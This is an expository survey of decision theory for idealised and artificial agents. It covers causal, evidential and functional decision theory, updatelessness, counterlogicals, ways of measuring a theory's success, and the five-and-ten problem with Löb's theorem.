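An ordinary causal graph has no place for a decision procedure, only for the decision. The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues add one. Each ordinary variable gets a second variable, marked with a tilde, for the rule that generates it. In Newcomb's problem, D is the decision, P the prediction and U the utility. D̃ is the agent's decision rule and P̃ is the rule by which the predictor predicts. Leaving out the rule for utility, the arrows run

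D̃ → D → U

D̃ → P̃ → P → U.

There is no arrow from D to P, because the act does not cause the prediction. Both come from D̃.

| Theory | What the agent does in the graph | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on D | D is evidence about D̃, and so about P |
| CDT | Sets D, cutting the arrow from D̃ | None |
| FDT | Sets D̃ | P changes along with D |

In the copies' dilemma, the graph also depends on what it means to set a decision rule. Both copies get their rules from the same source code. Setting a rule could mean that a technician alters it in one machine after installation, which leaves the other machine unchanged, or that the source code itself produces a different rule wherever it runs. MacDermott and colleagues call these physical and logical causation. An agent that chooses its rule by physical causation takes one box, because the predictor responds to the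 rule, but it still defects against its copy. Cooperation requires logical causation, which adds an arrow from the agent's rule to the copy's.

That arrow is hard to find. The randomised trials that inform a CDT agent could assign decision rules instead of acts, but they would show only what a rule physically causes. Nobody has described an experiment that would show what depends on the output of an algorithm as such. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the right graph, and regard finding it as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

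Game theorists usually avoid the issue by holding the other players' policies fixed when one player considers a change. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption in their "embedded equilibrium" and include the functional relations between agents in the game's description. This gives the players a shared method for working out how others would respond to a change of behaviour, but someone has to supply the relations.

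MacDermott and colleagues suggest a way around much of this. An agent could condition on its decision rule, choosing the rule that it would be the best news to learn it follows. It would then need only records of how similar agents fared, and would still take one box and cooperate with its copy. They think this is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion. That weakens the practical case for FDT, although it won't persuade anyone who adopted FDT because of the smoking lesion.

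### Supposing something impossible

If a deterministic program outputs "cooperate", then the supposition that it outputs "defect" on the same input is logically false, like 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Such a supposition is called a counterlogical, though much of the literature uses the wider term "counterpossible". In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "if this program defected, both copies would get 1" and "if this program defected, both copies would get a million" are equally valid. FDT requires the first to be true and the second false.

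People seem to manage this kind of reasoning well enough. Soares and Fallenstein ask, as an example, what would happen to encryption on the Internet if P equalled NP, which roughly means that any problem whose answers are quick to check would also be quick to solve. It seems right that much of the encryption would fail, and this would still seem right if someone proved that P and NP differ. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give a programmer a procedure to implement.

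Soares and Fallenstein tried two ways of making the reasoning precise, both meant to formalize updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai first proposed.

One attempt used a graph with a node for each algorithm. To evaluate an action, the agent sets its own algorithm's node to that action and recalculates everything that depends on it. In the copies' dilemma, one node determines both acts, so the agent cooperates. But the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in the world, even if the copy runs on different hardware or is written in another language. It would also have to represent imperfect copies. An opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time needs an arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. Finally, a change to the agent's node plainly affects a program that calls the agent's algorithm, but it is unclear how it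 should affect one that never mentions the algorithm and relies on a rough model of how such agents behave.

The other attempt used proofs instead of the graph. The environment is a program that contains the agent, so the agent can look for a proof, in a standard theory of arithmetic, that taking an action leads to a particular outcome. It checks each action for the best outcome, then for the next best, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. For two copies, there is no proof that either action leads to 3, but there is a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. It never has to locate its copy, because the proof already accounts for what the copy does.

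No computer could run this procedure as it stands, because it requires determining whether a proof exists, however long the search might take. Soares and Fallenstein accept this in a definition of good choice. A more serious limit is that the procedure does not help when outcomes depend on chance or the necessary proofs do not exist.

It can also return the wrong answer in a simple case. Suppose that a program can output High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, that it always outputs Low, and that we use the procedure to find what its best action would have been. We can prove that the program does not output Medium. We can therefore also prove that if it outputs Medium, the result is 3, because an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. If the search checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium. The procedure avoids this mistake when it analyses itself, but it still cannot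 be trusted about other programs, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right notion of a counterfactual.

Perhaps FDT can do without counterlogicals. Kocurek points out that "my decision algorithm" is ambiguous, just as "if the mayor were taller" could be about the current mayor being taller or about a taller person holding the office. Similarly, an agent can suppose that the particular function it runs gives a different output, which is impossible, or that it runs a different function, which is possible. The two suppositions are equivalent only for an agent that is certain it would be running the same function even if that function's output were different. Few people have this certainty, but an artificial agent with access to its source code might, so the problem of counterlogicals remains for the agents FDT was meant for.

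Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function, and concluded that it gains nothing. The predictor has a model of the agent's actual function, so the agent must imagine that model changing too, which brings back the original difficulty. Whether they are right seems to depend on how the agent and the predictor are connected. If the predictor reads whatever program the agent runs, it would have read a different program had the agent run one, so the agent can imagine both changes without imagining anything impossible. The same is true of two copies installed from one disk. But if two agents arrived at the same program independently, as two species might each discover arithmetic, then the other would still have run that program had one of them run something else. Two such agents that ask what would happen if they ran a different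 program will defect and get 1 each, while two that ask what would happen if their shared function had a different output will get 2 each.

Kocurek answers two further objections for cases where the impossible supposition is unavoidable. One, from Wolfgang Schwarz, is that impossible suppositions could break the rules of probability. Under the supposition that A is both true and false, A and not-A would each have probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies by distinguishing the agent's "not" from the theorist's. Supposing something impossible means interpreting the agent's words differently, and the probabilities still obey the usual rules as the theorist states them.

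The other objection is that an agent has no way to find out which counterlogicals are true. Kocurek proposes that it consider alternative interpretations that make the supposition true, and check what else is true under them. He accepts that there are a great many interpretations and that context must settle which are reasonable. In the copies' dilemma, the choice of interpretation seems to determine what the agent should do, since reinterpreting "the output of this program" for both machines favours cooperating, while reinterpreting it for only one favours defecting. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn which dependencies to assume by seeing which assumptions lead to the best results in typical situations.

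### Keeping a low card secret

FDT also differs from CDT in that it doesn't update on what the agent has seen. A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows why an agent might want this. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. He loses p² dollars if it is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants p to be as low as possible. Bob knows how she makes decisions.

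Alice sees a low card. If she hides it, she loses between 25 cents and a dollar, depending on what Bob expects of her. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows a low card, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card, hide a high one | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

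Showing low cards only occasionally also costs her money. If she shows a fraction r of them, Bob assigns probability 1/(2 − r) to a high card when he sees no card, and her expected loss is 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars. This loss rises from 25 cents when r is 0 to about 33 cents when r is one half, and to 50 cents when r is 1.

To keep the secret, Alice has to take account of a card she didn't draw. She gives up 25 cents when her card is low in order to save 75 cents when it is high. Demski and Garrabrant say that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. In Nesov's problem, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for, say, $100. On heads, it pays the agent, say, $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100. Before the toss, however, a policy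 of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero.

UDT recommends hiding the low card and paying the $100. Before observing anything, the agent picks the policy that looks best by its prior beliefs, and then does what that policy prescribes for what it sees. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* contrasts this with "updateful" EDT, which picks the best action given everything the agent knows when it acts. The essay defines the updateless policy as best with respect to *some* prior, and the choice of prior matters because an agent whose prior already includes the coin landing tails will refuse to pay.

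Choosing a policy is not enough. If Alice compares policies after updating on her low card, the policy of showing low cards still looks better, because she gives no weight to the possibility of a high card. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define an updateless theory as one that selects the decision rule and does not condition on the observation. They apply the distinction to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full.

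| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copies' dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one full can expect $11,000. One that would take only the large box when it is full, and the $1,000 when it is not, can expect $990,010. But the second agent must leave $1,000 behind even when it sees the million dollars in the large box, which Kocurek and others find very hard to accept. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue her only if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Once she is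 there, paying gains her nothing, yet many people think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two problems equivalent and attribute the difference in intuitions to how vividly each story describes the loss.

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent in a realistic world could be updateless. Alice has only two cards to consider, but an agent that is smaller than the world it lives in would have to weigh observations that it never made and may not be able to describe.

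### Changing the agent's beliefs instead

A CDT agent can sometimes reach the same policies without changing how it evaluates actions. Suppose Newcomb's predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. At even odds, purely causal reasoning favours one box by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far this idea extends in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, where "ex ante" means judged in advance, by conditioning on the policy.

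A CDT agent's rule for judging whether it is the simulation can cost it as much as its choice of counterfactual model. Suppose a predictor is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. The agent then makes one decision if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. A rule called Generalised Thirding assigns beliefs in proportion to how many times the agent can expect to be in each position, which makes the chance of being the simulation one third. A rival rule, halfing, keeps the coin at even odds and makes the chance one quarter. With the usual prizes, the agent takes one box under either rule. If the transparent box holds $400,000, however, the expected value in advance is $750,000 for taking one box and $650,000 for taking both. An agent that follows Generalised Thirding still finds one box better, by about $67,000,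 but an agent that follows halfing finds two boxes better by $50,000.

Literal simulations are not essential. Cooper and colleagues describe any predictor or similar agent by a dependence function, which gives the probabilities of its acts for each policy the agent might adopt. They then look for beliefs under which the best policy in advance is ratifiable, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it sees no causal reason to depart from it. There are several ways to find such beliefs:

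- If the dependence function is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients in the agent's action probabilities, some number of simulations reproduces it exactly.
- If it is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as desired, and some of the resulting ratifiable policies approach the best one.
- If it is differentiable, the agent can use a model that is accurate only for small changes to the policy it expects to follow. A generalised form of Thirding then gives suitable beliefs without positing simulations at all.

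The dependence function specifies how others' behaviour varies with the agent's own policy, which is much the same information that FDT takes from its graph. The approach moves this information into the agent's beliefs about who and where it is, and those beliefs can become strange. If two twins wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin she is, but she may still have to give some credence to being the other for the method to work.

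Having the right beliefs also doesn't guarantee the right choice. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who makes her decision twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

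F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

If Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each of the two occasions, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it otherwise, three policies would be ratifiable. Dorothea would give herself a 6/7 chance of being a simulation, since there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea. Her expected utility in advance would be 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

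| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available, and the middle one is the worst. All three pass because a CDT agent considers changing its act at one decision point while everything else stays the same. With these beliefs, that amounts to checking whether a small shift in policy would raise its expected utility. A small shift does not help when expected utility is at a maximum, and to a first approximation it does not help at a minimum either. An agent that starts out expecting to cooperate 36% of the time therefore has no causal reason to do anything else.

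In other problems the best policy is not ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues describe a demon that poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any nonzero chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy also expects the wine to be safe. If it is the real agent, drinking gains it 1. If it is only part of the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink anyway. So drinking looks better, as long as the agent gives some credence to being real and none to situations that its policy rules out. The demon's response changes discontinuously as soon as the chance of drinking rises above zero.

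The method also fails if the agent and its simulation cannot randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor simulates it and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation does not take, or in a random box if the simulation declines. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, buying a box at random gains 50 cents on average, which is what CDT with Generalised Thirding recommends. If their coins always land the same way, the agent always buys the empty box, so it should decline. But whatever the agent believes about the simulation's choice, at least one box has at least an even chance of containing the $3, so if it might be the real agent, it expects to gain by paying $1 for that box.

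## What it means for one counterfactual model to do better

In Newcomb's problem, agents who condition on their act can expect $990,000 and agents who intervene on it can expect $11,000. Whether a two-boxer would have earned $979,000 more with the other model is itself a counterfactual question, and the answer depends on what else would have changed. If she had switched models last week, the predictor would probably have filled the opaque box. If she had switched a minute before choosing, with the box already empty, she would have left with nothing instead of $1,000. So the claim that one model earns more than another needs a measure that specifies which agents to compare and what to hold fixed.

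### The argument from wealth

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so over many rounds Erica would average $900,000 and Chloe $101,000.

If Erica argues that the rational choice is the one with the highest expected return, she already assumes that EDT is right. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* that the expected return in this argument is the conditional expectation, which is what EDT maximizes. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which one-boxers end up richer and the best explanation is that they choose well.

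Causal theorists reply that one-boxers were offered more money. Anyone who left with a million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while most two-boxers had a choice between $1,000 and nothing. Wells illustrates the reply with an observer who puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both, the one-boxers get much richer, although each of them would have done better still by taking both. Wells argues that a predictor who relies on a brain scan is no different, because the predictor rewards people for a property of their brains. The comparison is imperfect because what the scan detects, unlike eye colour, might depend on how people reason about the boxes.

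In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a two-boxer complains that the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions. Greene considers this inaccurate in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

Both sides agree that a fair comparison requires the agents to face the same choice, but they disagree about what makes two choices the same. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* describes three answers, and the set of winners is different under each.

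| Two agents face the same choice if they share | Richer in Newcomb's problem | Richer with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The same information when they choose (Ahmed) | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The same facts outside their control (Schwarz) | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The same general type of problem (FDT) | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz prefers to hold fixed the facts outside the agent's control, but admits to having no argument for this that an opponent would have to accept, and thinks the other camps have none either.

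A betting example from Frank Arntzenius, which Schwarz retells, shows how much the comparison depends on the grouping. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether her bet will win.

| | Bets on the Yankees | Bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor announces a win | +$1 | +$2 |
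| Predictor announces a loss | −$2 | −$1 |
| Average over all games | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor announces, while a CDT agent, according to Schwarz, bets on the Yankees. Red Sox bettors always do better than Yankees bettors who hear the same announcement, but they do worse over all games because they mostly hear that they will lose. Someone who thinks one-boxers' greater wealth vindicates one-boxing has to explain why greater wealth doesn't vindicate CDT here. Ahmed can reply that we should compare only agents with the same information, but Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging decision theories by EDT's own standard.

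Wells tries to avoid the problem by giving everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor, assumed here to be perfect, has forecast which she will do. It turned a light on if the box held the cheque and it expected her to take the box for free. It left the light off if the box held the bill and it expected her to pay. In the other two cases, it tossed a coin to decide whether to turn the light on. The agent can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

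An EDT agent who sees whether the light is on will pay for a box she could take free. If the light is on and she pays, the predictor must have expected her to pay, so the box contains the cheque and she gains $3,000. If she takes the box free instead, the chance that it contains the cheque is only two thirds, and she gains $2,667 on average. If the light is off, paying again looks slightly better, at −$3,667 against −$4,000. Before looking, however, she values paying for the box at −$2,000 and taking it free at $1,000. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box free either way, and gains $1,000 on average.

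The EDT agent can't blame poorer boxes, because only the coin determines what they contain. She might reply that she would have done just as well had she been able to bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind herself either and still comes out ahead. This is a good argument against EDT applied one act at a time. It doesn't favour CDT over updateless EDT, because an updateless EDT agent would choose the policy of looking and taking the box for free, and earn the same $1,000.

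Giving agents equal opportunities is not always simple. In Gallow's dialogue, a predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose. Chloe, one of the characters, first tests a choice by whether the other door would have earned more in the same games. If she always chooses the black door, she averages $20, and white would have averaged $80. If she always chooses white, the figures are reversed, so both doors fail her test. She later revises the test, and eventually judges agents by how much wealth they create in the long run instead of how much they have.

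### Varying the act or varying the theory

Greene compares decision theory to a drug trial, in which researchers vary a treatment and watch what happens to patients. In an imagined trial of Newcomb's problem, they could vary either the act or the decision theory. If they vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, agents who take both boxes earn $1,000 more. If they assign theories to agents before the predictor makes its forecast, agents given a theory that recommends taking one box earn far more. Greene favours varying the theory because it would be odd for an agent to do worse because she is rational.

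In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so smoking does better in both trials. Like FDT, Greene's approach therefore supports taking one box and smoking, but it doesn't require supposing anything logically impossible.

It also has limits that FDT doesn't. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect the forecast. Greene says that such a trial would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. Greene also excludes problems that reward or punish a theory by name. A demon who kills followers of CDT is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who receives a flu treatment would not show that the treatment fails.

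### Setting everyone's decision theory

Sjölander gives this kind of trial a precise form. In his model, an agent is one complete setting of the background factors, such as genes and upbringing, that explain why people differ. Each agent also has a decision theory, D, and a picture of the world, M, which together determine its act when the theory is EDT or CDT. The measure of a theory d is

E(U(d)),

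which is the average utility the population would have if someone set every agent's D to d. Sjölander imagines a policymaker who could promote a theory through education or regulation. Like CDT, the policymaker uses an interventional expectation, but intervenes on the theory instead of the act.

His theorems assume that agents have correct beliefs about the quantity they maximise under their theory, so EDT agents know the true conditional expectations and CDT agents know the true interventional ones. The theorems also assume his condition, described earlier, that a theory affects utility only through the act.

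Theorem 1 requires only that agents have the correct beliefs. If everyone follows EDT, everyone chooses the same act, and the same is true of CDT, because both theories maximise averages over the whole population, which are the same for every agent.

Theorem 2 adds the condition that only the act matters. Under that condition, CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act to everyone, including EDT. Such a theory scores E(U(a)), where a is the act it prescribes, while CDT scores the maximum of E(U(a)) over all available acts. In the clinic described earlier, 40% of patients would recover under CDT, and 30% would recover under EDT if its followers relied on the records.

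If a theory affects outcomes only through the act it selects, scoring theories by E(U(d)) amounts to scoring acts by their interventional expectation. CDT maximises that expectation by definition, so the proof is short. An EDT agent could also object that the conditional expectations Sjölander gives her describe the population before the policymaker intervened. The clinic's records come from physicians who based their choices on age. If everyone now chooses by one rule, the choice is no longer evidence about age, and an EDT agent who knows this has no reason to rely on the old records.

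By Theorem 3, under both assumptions, no theory does better than Sjölander's personal decision theory (PDT), which tailors the act to each agent. Suppose 70% of people get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and the other 30% get the reverse.

| Everyone follows | What people do | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| A theory that recommends abstaining | All abstain | 0.3 |
| CDT | All smoke | 0.7 |
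| PDT | 70% smoke, 30% abstain | 1 |

This result depends almost entirely on agents knowing their own counterfactual utility. Suppose instead that they rely on a test that identifies either type correctly with probability q. If everyone follows the test, the average utility is q, compared with 0.7 if everyone smokes. They should therefore follow it only if q is above 0.7, and a test that is right 60% of the time would leave them worse off. The comparison with CDT is also uneven, because the assumption of correct beliefs gives PDT agents information about themselves that it doesn't give CDT agents. A CDT agent who knew her own type and conditioned on it would also get 1, so the gap of 0.3 measures the value of that information more than the merit of the decision rule. Sjölander notes that for a single agent with correct beliefs, the evidential and causal utilities of an act are the same.

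### The effect of the theory on the prediction

Theorems 2 and 3 no longer apply if a theory can influence the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but Sjölander can still compute the measure. Let x be the $1,000 and z the $1,000,000, and let π(d) be the probability that the predictor expects two boxes if everyone follows d. CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one, so

E(U(CDT)) = x + z(1 − π(CDT))

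E(U(EDT)) = z(1 − π(EDT)).

Write Δ for π(CDT) − π(EDT), the effect of the theory on the prediction. Subtracting one line from the other gives x − zΔ, so CDT does better exactly when

Δ < x/z = 0.001.

| What the predictor responds to | π(CDT) | π(EDT) | Δ | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent reasons, with 99% accuracy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
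| How the agent reasons, very faintly | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | $491,000 | $500,000 |
| Only age and schooling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |

A predictor that uses only age and schooling could still be very accurate if they happen to correlate with people's choices. An EDT agent decides by that correlation, and takes one box if the probability of a two-boxing prediction is more than 0.001 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. That difference can be 0.98 while Δ is zero, and then every EDT agent gives up $1,000 for nothing. Wells's comparison with eye colour is therefore apt if Δ is below 0.001 and misleading if it is above. Descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually don't settle which is the case, because they give the predictor's accuracy but not the reason for it.

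PDT also recommends taking both boxes. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they recommend the same act to everyone. PDT therefore earns as much as CDT, and any theory that always recommends one box, including FDT, earns as much as EDT. A theory that randomises can sometimes earn slightly more than CDT or EDT. For example, if an agent takes both boxes with probability p and the predictor expects this with probability p², the best p is 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

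These results need not change a two-boxer's mind. Schwarz agrees that someone who could choose, before the prediction, how to reason should choose to be a one-boxer, and says everyone accepts this. The dispute is about someone already standing in front of the boxes, who is not choosing a value of D.

### Survival under selection

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* measures success by which agents spread through a simulated population. The simulation starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors, who represent CDT. In each generation, 10,000 agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners. Two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Before each round, each player receives a signal of the other's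 type that is right 90% of the time. Agents with higher scores are then more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and 0.1% of the population changes type at random.

At the start, FDT agents cooperate only if the signal identifies their partner as another FDT agent. The paper's formulas for the first generation give these average payoffs against each kind of partner:

| Agent | Against a CDT agent | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
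|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| CDT | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

FDT agents come to dominate the population. But they do slightly worse than CDT agents against both other types, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. Their whole advantage comes from encounters in which they recognise each other. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, they never cooperate, and they spread no faster than CDT agents. If CDT agents start with a majority of about nine to one, the ratio stays there unless random changes of type produce more FDT agents. The FDT agents begin to cooperate with one another once the two groups are about equal in size.

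Selection and Sjölander's measure can also rank agents differently. His framework leaves out interactions between agents, but the idea extends easily to this game if everyone has the same type. A population of cooperators would average 7, a population of FDT agents 6.7 because of mistaken signals, and a population of CDT agents 4. A policymaker would therefore choose unconditional cooperation, even though cooperators do worst in the mixed population.

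In another simulation, each agent faces a predictor with transparent boxes containing $1,000 and possibly $10,000. When the predictor is 99% accurate, even an all-CDT population becomes mostly FDT within 200 generations, once random changes introduce a few FDT agents. When the prizes and accuracies are random, FDT agents dominate in three of six runs. The author hopes this experiment can settle whether it is rational to leave the $1,000 behind. But blue eyes would spread in the same way in a simulation of Wells's observer, and nobody would conclude that having blue eyes is rational.

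A third game shows how much the programmer's choices can matter. Players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, while the CDT agents guess 23.68. The CDT agents miss because the program makes them ignore one another's guesses, which the author concedes is rather shallow. CDT doesn't require this, because an agent can predict guesses it doesn't cause. If the CDT agents predicted one another's guesses too, everyone except the random guessers would choose 20, and FDT's advantage would disappear.

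### The view from outside the problem

All these comparisons describe a problem with a gap where the agent goes, then put different agents into the gap. Demski and Garrabrant point out that doing this requires having already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they consider most of the task. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring define an agent's intelligence by imagining a very intelligent designer who looks at the world from outside and selects a program to put into it. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about this proposal, that an agent inside the world cannot step out of it to decide how to think.

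A policymaker could estimate Δ, the effect of the theory on the prediction, by assigning decision theories at random to thousands of people and counting how often the predictor fills the box under each theory. The agent in front of the boxes has only one theory and one prediction. She could learn from records of earlier players how often the predictor was right, but that is the association, not Δ. To work out Δ, she would need a counterfactual model to judge whether the prediction would have been different if she had reasoned differently.

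## Agents that can prove facts about their own choice

The agent in front of the boxes can suppose that she takes one box or that she takes two, but an agent that works out its own choice before acting may not be able to consider both options this way.

Computer programs are the obvious candidates for agents that can prove facts about their own choices. A program's output on a given input is a logical fact, and the standard Bayesian framework gives every logical fact probability 1. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code therefore knows what it will do. Realistic agents miss many of the logical consequences of their beliefs, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that they may still discover what they will do.

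### Zero divided by zero

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and is certain that it will take the $5. To evaluate the other bill by conditioning, it needs

P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10) = 0/0,

which has no value. The agent may know perfectly well what a $10 bill is worth, but the formula gives it no way to use that knowledge.

To keep the program running, a programmer could have it substitute some number whenever the division fails. If the number is 0, the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, as it was certain it would, so it gets $5 less than it could have. If the number is 20, the agent takes the $10, and its certainty was mistaken.

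Intervening avoids the division, but it requires a causal model with a separate variable for the agent's act, and an agent that appears in the world as a piece of code doesn't start with one. Another option is to drop probabilities and search for proofs of what each action leads to, as Soares and Fallenstein did, but this approach has a stranger problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe the choice between the two bills with a pair of short programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code. The agent, A, works like this:

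1. Search for a long but limited time for a proof of some statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

The universe, U, outputs 10 if A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5.

The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

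The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. With □X for "X is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

Suppose a system can prove that if it proves a particular statement, then that statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove this implication for every statement.

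Now let P be "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent outputs 5. (If it finds some other proof with x greater than y first, it still outputs 5.)
3. The universe therefore outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not output 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
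5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the two programs and elementary logic, so the agent's own formal system can go through them too. It proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Because the agent's search has a limit, a rigorous version needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and one exists.

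The agent has made no logical error. P is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious", and they call any low estimate that holds only because it stops the agent from taking the action a "spurious counterfactual". Searching for longer doesn't help, since an agent that stops early misses the proof and gets $10, while a more thorough one finds it and gets $5.

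The agent loses $5 because it treats "if I take the $10, I get nothing" as a reason not to take the $10, when the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The loss doesn't come from missing facts, since the agent has the complete source code of its world.

The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for a proof of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better action. This agent takes the $10, since it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But they note that a spurious proof can also be short, and that it hardly gets longer when the universe is harder to predict. Replacing the universe with a complicated program that always gives the same result as the original would therefore make the shortest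 proof spurious.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows he will take the $10 may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that he would have to have gone blind, but he still takes the $10. A formal agent can make equally absurd predictions about taking the $10 and never take it.

### The cosmic ray

A natural response is that no agent can be completely certain of its own behaviour. A program may know its source code perfectly without knowing the condition of the hardware it runs on. It therefore gives every action a probability above zero, so every conditional expectation is defined.

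Demski and Garrabrant answer that an expectation can have a value without being reasonable. In their example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but the agent would then be insane, with many other bad consequences, so it goes left. If the agent goes left only because of this reasoning, something has gone wrong.

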